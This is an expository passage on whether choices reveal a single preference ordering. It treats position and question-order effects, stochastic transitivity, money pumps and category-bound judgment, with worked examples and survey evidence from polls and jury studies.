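Option order is the simplest example of a setting that should not affect choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, ask when choices that depend on order still come from one ranking. Their main condition, partition independence, requires that choosing from a whole list give the same result as splitting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners. They prove that this holds exactly when the chooser has one ranking, possibly with ties, and, for each group of tied options, either always takes the first or always takes the last.

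We can test whether position lock is a sign of indifference, because if it is, locks have to be transitive. If the hens and the money lock on first place, and the money and the trees do too, then the hens and the trees must as well. Also, two pairs that share an option can't lock on opposite places.

Suppose a respondent has a bias of 3 in log-odds toward the first option, and prefers the hens to the money by 2 and the money to the trees by 2. Both of these pairs lock, meaning that the first option wins the majority in either order, because the bias is larger than the preference. But the respondent prefers the hens to the trees by 4, so the hens win in either order. If both locks reflected indifference, the respondent would also be indifferent between the hens and the trees, so at least one lock must hide a preference. Transitive locks would not prove that a respondent is indifferent, because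 someone with the same preferences and a bias of 7 would lock on every pair.

Position bias that varies with topic can also fit a single ordering. Rubinstein and Salant's theorem covers satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that a chooser takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. Suppose every option about hens is satisfactory and no sum of money is. The respondent will take the first of two options about hens and the second of two sums of money, and will choose hens over money in either order. A researcher would find opposite position biases in the two topics, even though the respondent has a single ordering with two levels.

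Rubinstein and Salant also consider someone who ranks combinations of option and place, perhaps because a search engine lists better results higher. Such a ranking excludes very few sets of answers. Three options make three pairs, or six questions counting both orders, so there are 64 possible sets of answers. Leaving noise aside, 62 of these fit some ranking of options and places. The other two are the cycles, one in each direction, in which the order of the options never changes the choice. Partition independence allows 20 of the 64, and a strict ranking that ignores place allows six.

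*A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (Ishii, Kovach and Ulku, 2020) presents a later model that adds chance. The chooser searches the list to a random depth and then chooses among the options seen. With two options, this is the previous section's account in which position sometimes replaces the comparison, because the respondent takes the first option whenever the search stops there.

### What remains after a reversal

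Suppose the conversation about debt changed nothing relevant, and the respondent still reversed their choice. Then no ranking of the options alone fits both settings. But the reversal may affect only a few pairs. If the plain survey gives the order hens, money, trees and the conversation changes it to money, hens, trees, then hens and money rank above trees in both settings.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) build a partial ranking from the comparisons that come out the same in every setting. They call x unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any setting. When each setting has its own utility function, and every set of options can arise in every setting, this means that x has the higher utility in every setting. If the order of a pair differs between settings, the partial ranking leaves that pair unranked.

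In one of their models, a person's utility is u(y) + d·v(z), where y and z are amounts of two goods and the weight d depends on the setting. A version with hens and money shows how preferences can be coherent within topics but not across them. In this version, $500 and ten hens each have a basic value of 1, $1,000 and 100 hens each have a basic value of 2, and the values for hens are multiplied by d.

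| Weight on hens | $500 | $1,000 | Ten hens | 100 hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| d = 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |

The respondent prefers either sum of money to either number of hens when the weight is low, and the reverse when it is high. Within each topic, the respondent ranks the options the same way at both weights, so the partial ranking puts $1,000 above $500 and 100 hens above 10. It does not rank money against hens.

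Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation never contains a cycle, even if the person's choices are inconsistent, but the proof assumes that the data include choices from sets of every size. In their example, someone chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, but takes a when all three are available. Because a is chosen from the full set, c is not unambiguously chosen over a, and the cycle disappears. If the data consist only of pairs, as in most forced-choice surveys, the cycle remains. Noisy answers are also a problem because a single stray choice of y when x is available means that x is no longer unambiguously chosen over y. A researcher would instead have to check whether y ever wins a clear majority.

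Salant and Rubinstein are more cautious about what such a ranking means. They argue that equating what people choose with what is good for them is a strong assumption. They also show that a ranking recovered from conflicting choices can mix up preferences with the procedure for choosing. In one example, what a person likes and what catches their attention affect the recovered ranking in the same way, so the two can't be told apart from the ranking alone.

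### A cycle made from coherent settings

If the researcher pools answers across settings, reversals can produce a pattern that doesn't appear in any single setting. For example, the respondent might have a strict ranking in each of three settings, the third being a conversation about a heatwave.

| Setting | Ranking | Hens over money | Money over trees | Trees over hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain survey | Hens, money, trees | Yes | Yes | No |
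| Conversation about debt | Money, trees, hens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation about a heatwave | Trees, hens, money | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three pooled equally | Cycle | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with settings in place of voters. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers would give the three options equal utility, since each wins half its comparisons. An analyst who looked only at the utilities would report indifference. No pair keeps its order in all three settings, so Bernheim and Rangel's partial ranking places none of the options above another. Chawla and colleagues fit mixtures of several orderings to the choices of language models and people, hypothesizing that apparent cycles can arise this way.

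A researcher who knows the setting of each answer can separate the answers by setting and find the three rankings. A researcher who doesn't know the settings can still group the answers by session. If each session takes place in just one of these settings and there is no noise, no session contains a cycle. A respondent who instead made each of the three choices independently, with a 2/3 chance of following the cycle, would produce a complete cycle in a third of sessions (8/27 in the same direction and 1/27 in reverse).

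At most two of the statements "hens over money", "money over trees" and "trees over hens" can be true in any strict ranking, so in any mixture of such rankings the three pooled shares add up to at most 2. The shares in the example add up to 2. If each share were 75%, the total would be 2.25, and no mixture of rankings could explain the choices, however many settings there were.

Salant and Rubinstein describe a reversal that choices between pairs would not reveal. A person ranks x above y above z, and picks the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. The person therefore sometimes picks each option in every pair, as if all three were tied. When offered all three, the person picks x or z but never y. No ranking can explain both results, because never picking y from the three implies that another option ranks above it, while the pairwise choices imply that none does.

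### Stochastic transitivity

So far the choices within each setting have had no noise. When they do, researchers need a version of transitivity for frequencies. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, call the weak and strong forms the two best known. Write P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y, and suppose P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least one half. Then

- weak stochastic transitivity holds if P(x, z) is also at least one half
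- strong stochastic transitivity holds if P(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z).

The probabilities can describe one person's repeated choices or the shares of a population, as He and Natenzon note. The voting example violates both forms, even though no individual setting violates either.

It is tempting to treat a violation of the strong form as evidence against a single ordering. But unequal noise can cause one too. Take three options with average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and independent, normally distributed noise. The standard deviation is 3 for x, but only 0.1 for y and z. Thurstone's formula gives these probabilities:

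| Choice | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | Φ(1 / √9.01) | 63% |
| y over z | Φ(1 / √0.02) | almost 100% |
| x over z | Φ(2 / √9.01) | 75% |

The strong form would require x to beat z almost every time. It fails because the respondent's view of x varies so much, even though x has the highest average throughout. The weak form holds, as it always does when the noise is normal and independent, because an option then wins at least half the time exactly when its average is at least as high as the other option's.

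Options from an unfamiliar topic might well be noisier than the rest, so violations involving one topic are not enough to show that the topic changes the ranking. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone compares the simpler Case V of his model with a version that allows unequal spread and offers a criterion for choosing between them.

Position bias can have the same effect. In an example from the previous section, the bias appeared only when hens were in the pair. After averaging over orders, the hens beat $1,000 in 52% of choices and $500 in 56%, while $1,000 beat $500 in 73%. These averages violate the strong form, since 56% is less than 73%, although the respondent has one fixed set of utilities. Chawla and colleagues use the strong form to test whether language models have a single ordering, and they repeat the test within fixed presentation orders, which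 guards against an effect of averaging but not against unequal noise.

Even the weak form can fail when each option has a fixed distribution of utilities, if the distributions have unusual shapes. Suppose x is equally likely to draw a utility of 2, 4 or 9, y to draw 1, 6 or 8, and z to draw 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, yet x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with probability 5/9. In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison (1963) examines 42 models that relax the assumptions of Case V and finds stochastic transitivity vulnerable in most of them. He suggests combining the weak form with the limit on the three shares described above, rather than using it alone.

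Researchers also have to allow for the number of triads they inspect. Fifty options make 19,600 triads, and if many choices are close, some triads will form cycles by chance. Researchers who find a cycle by searching need to confirm it with a fresh set of answers.

### Comparisons that never cross topics

Suppose a respondent prefers $1,000 to $500 and 100 hens to ten, but never has to choose between money and hens. There are six ways to merge these two rankings into one, and all fit the answers equally well. With ten options in each topic, there are 184,756 ways.

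How much one question across topics narrows the ranking depends on the answer. If the respondent prefers $500 to 100 hens, only one of the six possible rankings remains, because even the worse sum of money is preferred to the better number of hens. If the respondent prefers the hens, the other five remain.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model requires more than comparisons that link the topics. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a condition from Ford (1957). However we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group must beat some option in the other at least once. Like Bradley's requirement of connected comparisons, this excludes surveys that never compare the two groups. It also excludes surveys in which one group wins every comparison with the other. The model then has no best fit, because doubling the worth of every option in the winning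 group always improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit.

A respondent who always puts animals before money would cause this problem. The ranking across topics would be clear, but the gap between the topics, and any exchange rate based on it, would have no finite estimate. Yan (2014) points out that models with a term for home advantage, the equivalent of position bias, have the same problem, and proposes a small adjustment to the win–loss counts that makes a solution exist. The estimated gap then depends on the size of the adjustment. Similarly, when software pulls extreme estimates towards zero, the gap depends on how strongly it pulls them.

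Even when a finite fit exists, the whole comparison between topics may depend on a few questions. If only one pair links hens with money, any error in that pair shifts every hen option relative to every sum of money. Such errors include any advantage from a good position that remains after averaging over orders.

### Can a finer description remove every reversal?

A defender of single orderings could say that an apparent reversal only shows that the researcher has described the options too crudely. Some cases support this. In Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket but takes one when there are two. The choice between an apple and nothing seems to reverse when another apple is added, but taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so the outcomes differ. In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's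 invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host.

In *Weighing Goods*, John Broome (1991) describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

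The difficulty is that this method would make anyone's choices transitive. If we describe every option partly by what the person turned down, Maurice's three choices involve six different outcomes, each of which occurs only once. No set of choices could then form a cycle, so transitivity would rule nothing out. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about settings. If the description of an object includes every feature of the decision, each object is available in only one decision, and we can't use one choice as guidance about any other.

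Broome responds by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This restores some content to transitivity, but only by relying on a view about which preferences are reasonable. In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier defends a Humean approach, on which rationality doesn't dictate what people should care about and the agent's concerns determine which differences are relevant. Rubinstein and Salant, in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), likewise allow that a person's way of perceiving an object need not be objective. Researchers who take this approach need evidence of those concerns besides the reversal they want to explain, since otherwise they could excuse any reversal by inferring a concern from it.

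Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car is still red when another person picks it, so its color belongs to the description of the car. The moment when the owner decides does not carry over to another person's decision, so it belongs to the conditions of choice. By this test, the stranger's debts are part of the outcome, while the respondent's preceding conversation about debt is part of the conditions of choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

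The conversation might still have taught the respondent something about what debt does to people. If so, the new preference should last, and the researcher can check by repeating the plain survey later. If the respondent goes back to choosing the hens once the subject has changed, they probably weren't acting on a lesson about debt, unless they have forgotten it.

Another safeguard is to test predictions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that preferences should also extend to new cases. If a respondent prefers A to B, the researchers improve A in the respect that made it attractive and ask again. Someone who prefers the improved A to the original, and the original to B, should prefer the improved A to B. A real difference in what the respondent values should help predict the new answers,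 while a redescription that only fits the old answers does not.

### When a money pump applies

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they can cost a person money. Suppose someone prefers hens to money, money to trees and trees to hens, and has the right to decide which of the three will happen. They start with the trees and pay a trader a dollar to switch to the money, another to switch to the hens, and a third to switch back to the trees. They are now three dollars poorer with the same option they started with, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

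A trader could not keep profiting from the pooled cycle from the three settings if the setting stayed the same. In the plain survey, the respondent would pay to swap the trees for the money, and then the money for the hens, but would refuse to switch again. To continue, the trader would have to control the subject of conversation.

A trader who can change the topic can profit from the respondent without a cycle or a third option. The respondent pays a dollar to swap the money for the hens, talks about debt for a while, and pays another dollar to swap back. Whether this is exploitation depends on whether the conversation changed anything relevant. A diner who pays to change the wine each time the kitchen changes the main course gets a wine that suits the new dish.

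The trader also relies on the respondent not foreseeing the whole series of trades, since someone who does may refuse the first. People with incomplete preferences can also protect themselves by switching only to an option they would choose in every setting. If each setting has one ranking, every such switch is an improvement on all of the rankings, so no series of these switches can lead back to the start. Under this rule, the respondent whose preference between hens and money reverses between settings would keep whichever they already had.

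Noise can produce similar losses without any cycle or reversal. Suppose a respondent has fixed utilities, chooses the hens over the money 75% of the time, and considers each offer independently. If the fee is too small to affect the choice, then in the long run the respondent will hold the hens at about 75% of offers and swap them at 25% of those. They will hold the money at the other 25% of offers and swap it at 75% of those. They will therefore pay for a swap at 37.5% of all offers, so a trader can profit from a respondent who has a single ordering.

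## People: option order and question order

The respondents so far have been invented, but survey researchers measure order effects in real people with split-sample experiments. A random half of the sample gets one order and the other half gets the reverse. Each person sees only one version, so nobody can remember an earlier answer and repeat it. If the two halves differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the order.

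### Which option comes first

In 1984 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. Two thirds saw the list in its usual order and one third saw it in reverse. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) found that people favored the qualities near the top of the list they saw.

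| Quality | Place on the usual card | Chosen from the usual card | Chosen from the reversed card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Good manners came narrowly ahead of consideration on the usual card but 29 points behind it on the reversed one, while honesty came first on both. The underlying pattern of values changed less than the ranking did. In both groups, the answers reflected the same contrast between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity. People were not split between the cards purely at random, since those who saw the usual card were better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

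They attribute the effect to low effort. People who satisfice choose the first acceptable qualities and stop looking. Early items on a card also get more thought, because by the time people reach the later ones, thoughts about the earlier ones get in the way. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the second option interrupts thought about the first, and the last is still in mind when the respondent has to answer. Respondents who make little effort should therefore favor the first option on a card and the last option over the telephone.

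Telephone polls fit this prediction, although the effect is usually small. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) combined 548 experiments on two-option questions from Gallup surveys. The questions offered no "don't know" option, and the analysis left out people who volunteered that answer, so the data come close to forced choice. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last instead of first. The last option had a significant advantage in about 19% of the experiments, and the first option had one in fewer than 2%.

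On an evenly split question, a shift of 2.19 points corresponds to a bias of only about 0.04 in log-odds, compared with 1 to 4 in the earlier invented examples. If everyone shared that bias, averaging over the two orders would hardly shrink the utility gaps. But the average includes effects in opposite directions, so the effect on a typical question may have been larger.

The advantage of the last option was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among those with at least some college. It was also larger when the options were full sentences, and it grew by about 0.03 points for each question asked earlier in the interview. The advantage was smaller for questions that sounded complete before the interviewer had read any options, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?", perhaps because people began forming an answer during the pause. These findings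 support the low-effort theory. The contrast between cards and telephones is weaker evidence for it, because the card listed 13 options and the telephone questions had two.

Ballots are also visual lists, and candidates often gain from being listed first. In Texas primaries, each county sets the order of names at random. Darren Grant (2017), in *The ballot order effect is huge*, studied 24 statewide contests and found that moving from last to first raised a candidate's share of the vote by nearly ten percentage points in judicial and other low-profile races. The effect was much smaller in a few prominent races. California also draws its ballot order by lottery. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) found that in the state's general elections, order made a significant difference only to minor-party candidates and in nonpartisan contests, where voters have no major-party label to guide them.

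### Whether ignorance or indifference increases the bias

The ballot results suggest that position matters more when people know little about the options. Survey researchers had long assumed that people who feel strongly or are sure of their views would also be less affected by how a question is asked. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested this in 27 experiments on the order, wording and form of questions, and mostly found no difference between these people and others.

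One of their telephone questions was whether America's oil would all be used up in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25 years. Respondents then said how certain they were.

| Respondents | Chose "used up" when it came first | Chose "used up" when it came last | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 7.8% | 16.7% | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Not very certain | 28.7% | 47.0% | 18.3 | 0.79 |

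Option order had twice as much effect on the uncertain group as on the certain group, measured in percentage points. In log-odds the effects were about the same, and Krosnick and Schuman's test, which uses a logarithmic scale, found no difference. They defend that scale because a share already close to zero has little room to move. If position shifts the log-odds, both groups have the same bias, about 0.4. But if position sometimes replaces the comparison altogether, 18% of the uncertain people chose by position, compared with 9% of the certain people. A repeat of the experiment in 1983 gave the same pattern, with shifts of 12.8 points in the uncertain group and 6.0 in the certain group.

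Caring about an issue made no consistent difference to the order effect. In the first experiment with a question about divorce law, the effect was larger among people who called the issue important, but in the second it was smaller. There is slightly more evidence that knowledge matters. Krosnick and Schuman cite a 1985 study in which order had a little more effect on issues that respondents had never heard or read about than on those where their minds were already made up.

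People's position bias probably does depend somewhat on topic, and is most likely to appear on unfamiliar ones. But topics also differ in how hard the questions are to read. Holbrook and colleagues scored difficulty from 0 to 1, using the number of sentences and the length of sentences and words. An increase of 0.1 raised the advantage of the last option by about 1.8 points. A survey that describes hens in long sentences and money in just figures could therefore find more bias on hens even if the subject itself made no difference.

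### Which question comes first

An earlier question can affect how people answer the next one. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question and three points when comparing answers to the second.

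David Moore analyzed this poll and three others in 2002 and named the pattern in each. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) reports the shares for all four.

| Moore's name | Question | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| | Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |
| Contrast | Newt Gingrich is honest | 41% | 33% |
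| | Bob Dole is honest | 60% | 64% |
| Additive | Many or almost all whites dislike blacks | 41% | 53% |
| | Many or almost all blacks dislike whites | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% |
| | Joe Jackson should be eligible | 45% | 33% |

With about 500 people in each order, most of these shifts are too large to be due to chance, though Dole's rise of four points could be. In every pair, the item that scored higher when each was asked about first also scored higher when each was asked about second. But a pollster who used only one order for the questions about racial dislike would have got a misleading comparison. When the question about whites came first, the share of people who saw widespread dislike among blacks was 15 points higher than the share who saw it among whites. When the question about blacks came first, it was seven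 points lower than the share for whites.

Strong views don't reliably protect people from these effects. Fewer Americans supported the right to an abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if they had just considered a case of serious defect in the baby. In Krosnick and Schuman's first experiment on this, the shift was 28 points among people who found abortion a difficult issue and 10 among those who were certain, but three repeats found no significant difference between the two groups. Question order made no detectable difference when Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

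### The equality test

The four patterns look unrelated, but Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived a rule that should hold for all of them. For two yes–no questions A and B, the share of people who say yes to one and no to the other should be the same in both orders:

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

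This is called the QQ equality, for "quantum question". It has no adjustable parameters, so researchers can test it without fitting a model. The table shows the calculation for Clinton and Gore. It includes only people who answered yes or no to both questions, and the counts are calculated from Wang and Busemeyer's proportions.

| Who is honest | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
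| Both | 219 (49.0%) | 243 (56.3%) |
| Only Clinton | 20 (4.5%) | 11 (2.5%) |
| Only Gore | 79 (17.7%) | 86 (19.9%) |
| Neither | 129 (28.9%) | 92 (21.3%) |
| Total | 447 | 432 |

The two middle rows add up to 99 of 447 people (22.1%) with Clinton first and 97 of 432 (22.5%) with Gore first. Asking about Gore first raised the share who called both men honest by about seven points and lowered the share who called neither honest by about the same amount, so the share with mixed answers hardly changed. This is a weak test on its own because the difference between the two mixed shares has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a poll of this size could easily miss a violation of four or five points.

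The rule comes from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum mechanics, without any claim that the brain works by quantum physics. The model represents a person's belief as an arrow of length one, and a "yes" to a question as a direction or a larger subspace. The chance of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that subspace. After a yes, the belief becomes that projection, rescaled to length one, and the next question starts from there. Projecting onto the subspace for question A and then the one for question B usually gives a different result from the reverse order, which is why question order matters in the model.

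The proof is short. Let P be the projection for "yes" to A and Q the projection for "yes" to B. With A first, the chance of two yeses depends on PQP, and the chance of two noes on (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P). Because projecting twice is the same as projecting once, these add up to

1 − P − Q + PQ + QP

Swapping P and Q leaves this sum unchanged, so the chance of two matching answers is the same in both orders, as is the chance of two different answers.

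Wang, Solloway and colleagues found strong support for the equality in 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each (*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, 2014). Four of the surveys came from Gallup and 66 from the Pew Research Center, according to the news service Inside Science.

The questions about Rose and Jackson clearly break the rule, because 34% of people gave mixed answers in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer point out that Gallup's interviewers described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. The rule's derivation assumes that nothing affects the second answer except answering the first question, so the rule doesn't apply here. The simplest quantum rules also don't easily explain the results of leading questions. *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) reached this conclusion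 from an Ipsos poll based on a scene in the British sitcom, in which a civil servant shows how such questions can produce contradictory poll results.

### What passing the test shows

People can satisfy the equality with perfectly stable preferences or very unstable ones. It holds automatically if their answers never depend on order, and Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that it also holds exactly if people sometimes just repeat their first answer. Suppose that 50% of people would call Clinton honest and 68% would call Gore honest, independently of each other, but that 40% repeat their first answer whatever the second question is. Clinton's share then rises to 57% when he comes second, and Gore's falls to 61% when he does, almost as in the poll. In either order, 30% of people give mixed answers.

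Repetition does not explain the surveys well in general. In the Clinton–Gore poll only 22% gave mixed answers, and repetition can't explain why the gap between Gingrich and Dole widened. Kang also reports that Wang and colleagues tested a version of this explanation that predicts a shift proportional to the gap between the two questions, and found almost no such relation. But the example shows that satisfying the equality is not enough to establish the quantum model. A population in which some people hold firm views and others repeat their first answer can also satisfy it, as long as the mix is the same in both orders.

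A stricter test counts against the simplest quantum models. These models represent each answer as a single direction, so the chance of saying yes to B after yes to A must equal the chance of saying yes to A after yes to B. In the Clinton–Gore data, 92% of those who first called Clinton honest then said the same of Gore, but only 74% of those who first called Gore honest then said the same of Clinton. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) derived a set of such conditions and found that most of the available data sets violate them. Models that represent an answer by a larger subspace do not have to meet these conditions, but they are harder to check.

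Ozawa and Khrennikov's *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (2019) discusses a further problem. People asked question A, then B, then A again tend to repeat their first answer to A, and the standard quantum model can't produce both this repetition and an order effect. The equality is thus a striking regularity in survey answers, but its psychological meaning is unsettled. It applies to pairs of yes–no questions, and according to Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality*, it is very unlikely to extend to three questions or to questions with three answers. It therefore can't test whether someone's preferences among many options form one ranking.

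### Asymmetric carry-over

Researchers often counterbalance questions as they do options, asking A then B of half the sample and B then A of the other half, and averaging the answers. This works less well for questions than for options. If the share saying yes to A is a when A comes first and a + s when it comes second, the average is a + s/2, so half the carry-over from B remains. If the corresponding shift in B is t, the averages give the right difference between A and B only when s equals t.

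The baseball questions are the favorable case because both players lost 12 points when they came second. Averaging the two orders puts each player six points below his first-question share and leaves the gap between them at 19 points. Clinton's share rose 7 points when he came second, while Gore's fell 8. Their averages are 53.5% and 64%, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 10.5.

Carry-over between two questions is asymmetric when one affects answers to the other more than the reverse. The psychologist E. C. Poulton warned in the 1960s that balanced designs don't remove it, and Anthony Greenwald discussed the problem in *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976). Asymmetric carry-over can reverse a ranking. Suppose one question asks people to choose between hens and $1,000, and another between trees and $1,000. If thinking about trees makes the hens less appealing, but thinking about hens doesn't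 affect the appeal of the trees, the hens could fall below the trees in the ranking.

| | Asked first | Asked second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the hens over the money | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Choose the trees over the money | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The hens do better than the trees against the money when neither question has influenced the other, but the averages put the trees ahead. A larger sample would make the averages more precise without correcting this error.

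The simplest remedy is to analyze only the first question each person answers. This discards half the data, which makes the standard errors about 40% larger, but the other question can't have influenced those answers. Comparing the answers to a question when it is asked first and when it is asked second also measures the carry-over. Pooling the two sets of answers whenever the difference isn't significant is risky, because with 500 people in each order the comparison will usually miss a shift of less than six points. Researchers should decide in advance which answers to use. They can also ask each question of a separate sample, which avoids carry-over between the two questions but not from anything else in the interview.

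With more questions, a design can make each one follow every other equally often. Four questions need only four sequences: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Every question appears once in each position, and each of the 12 ordered pairs of neighbors occurs once. An analyst can then estimate how much each question affects the next, but must assume that it affects only the next question and has the same effect whichever question that is. The second assumption is doubtful, since a question about Clinton may affect an answer about Gore more than it affects an answer about oil. Filler questions and delays can weaken these effects, but researchers still need to check that they are gone.

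### From groups to one person

A split-sample experiment can show how much order changed a group's answers, but not which people it affected. Clinton's rise from 50% to 57% means that at least 7% of people would have answered differently if the questions had come in the other order. The figure could be as high as 93%, if 50% would have gone from no to yes and 43% from yes to no. Likewise, the average shift of 2.19 points in telephone polls could come from a small lean toward the last option in everyone, or from 2% of people who always choose it. If some people always choose the first option and equally many always choose the last, the group will show no bias.

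Krosnick and Alwin point out that giving every respondent a random order turns the order effect into random error for the group, but still leaves each person's answers distorted. A researcher also can't work out anyone's ranking from the majorities on several pairs, because people can each have a coherent ranking while the majorities form a cycle, as with the three settings in the earlier example.

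To learn how one person ranks the options, a researcher has to question that person repeatedly, presenting the options in both orders. People remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to seem consistent, a problem that split samples avoid. Long gaps between sessions reduce this problem but give people time to change their minds.

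## People: coherence within and across topics

A person can rank injuries sensibly and rank frauds sensibly, yet set penalties for the two that look wrong side by side. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) traces the two main explanations for such conflicts to different schools of thought. Economists have traditionally assumed that people already have preferences, which a question only measures. If so, the conflicts must come from something like mistaken beliefs about one topic or noisier answers on it. The rival view is that people construct a preference while they answer, so the result depends on the task and the setting.

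### Cases judged alone or beside another

Most people say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small. They compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings, so they don't conclude that eagles are bigger than cabins. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue that moral outrage depends on the same kind of comparison, which they call category-bound thinking. People judge a fraud against other frauds and an injury against other injuries, and the amounts they award reflect those comparisons.

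Their argument builds on an experiment about punitive damages, the money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment on top of compensation. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), people eligible for jury service largely agreed on how outrageous a company's behavior was and how severely it should be punished. Their dollar awards were much more erratic. As Sunstein and colleagues recount, a simple formula predicted the awards in 28 injury cases quite accurately:

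award = outrageousness of the behavior × severity of the harm × translation factor

The translation factor converts a wish to punish into dollars. If one juror's factor is five times another's, all of that juror's awards will be five times as large, but both jurors will rank the cases in the same order. Jurors can therefore disagree over dollars even if each of them is coherent. This disagreement causes trouble when different juries decide different cases, because a jury with a high factor may punish a minor wrong more heavily than another jury punishes a grave one.

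Category-bound thinking can make one person's judgments conflict. To test this, Sunstein and colleagues recruited 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. In one legal case, a carmaker had sold a leasing company 1,000 repainted luxury cars as new. In its paired case, a five-year-old had swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills because the "childproof" cap didn't meet federal standards, and her lungs were permanently weakened. Both companies made about $150 million a year and had already been ordered to pay $500,000 in compensation. Each participant judged one case alone, then read the other, said which company deserved more punishment, and judged the second case.

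Across three such pairs, the median award for a physical injury was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they had just read about a financial harm. Awards for the financial harms did not change significantly. Ratings of deserved punishment and the amounts people said they would give to public causes showed the same pattern. People offered more to causes such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers after considering one such as protecting dolphins.

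An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose a fraud scores 6 for seriousness among frauds and an injury scores 5 among injuries, but injuries as a category are 3 points more serious than frauds. If people ignore the category when they judge each case alone, they give the fraud the larger award, 6 against 5. When they compare the two cases, they take the category into account and rank the injury higher, 8 against 6. The ranking within each category stays the same because the 3 points apply to every injury.

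Sunstein and colleagues use the term "judgment reversal" for any large shift of this kind, even if the order of the two cases stays the same. Other studies found outright reversals. In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues, people who saw only one of two politicians judged the one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district more favorably than the one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw both preferred the second. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues found in 1993 that people would pay more for better consumer goods than for cleaner air, but chose cleaner air when they had to pick one.

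The punitive damages experiment only partly controlled for order. Either kind of harm could come first, but the case judged by comparison always came second. Awards for financial harm stayed steady, which is evidence against a general habit of raising the second award. But nobody judged two cases from the same category, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from crossing categories. The direction of the comparison may also matter. Sunstein and colleagues cite evidence that people see a bigger difference between China and North Korea when they compare China with North Korea than when they compare North Korea with China. This asymmetry could explain why injury awards rose so much while financial awards hardly fell.

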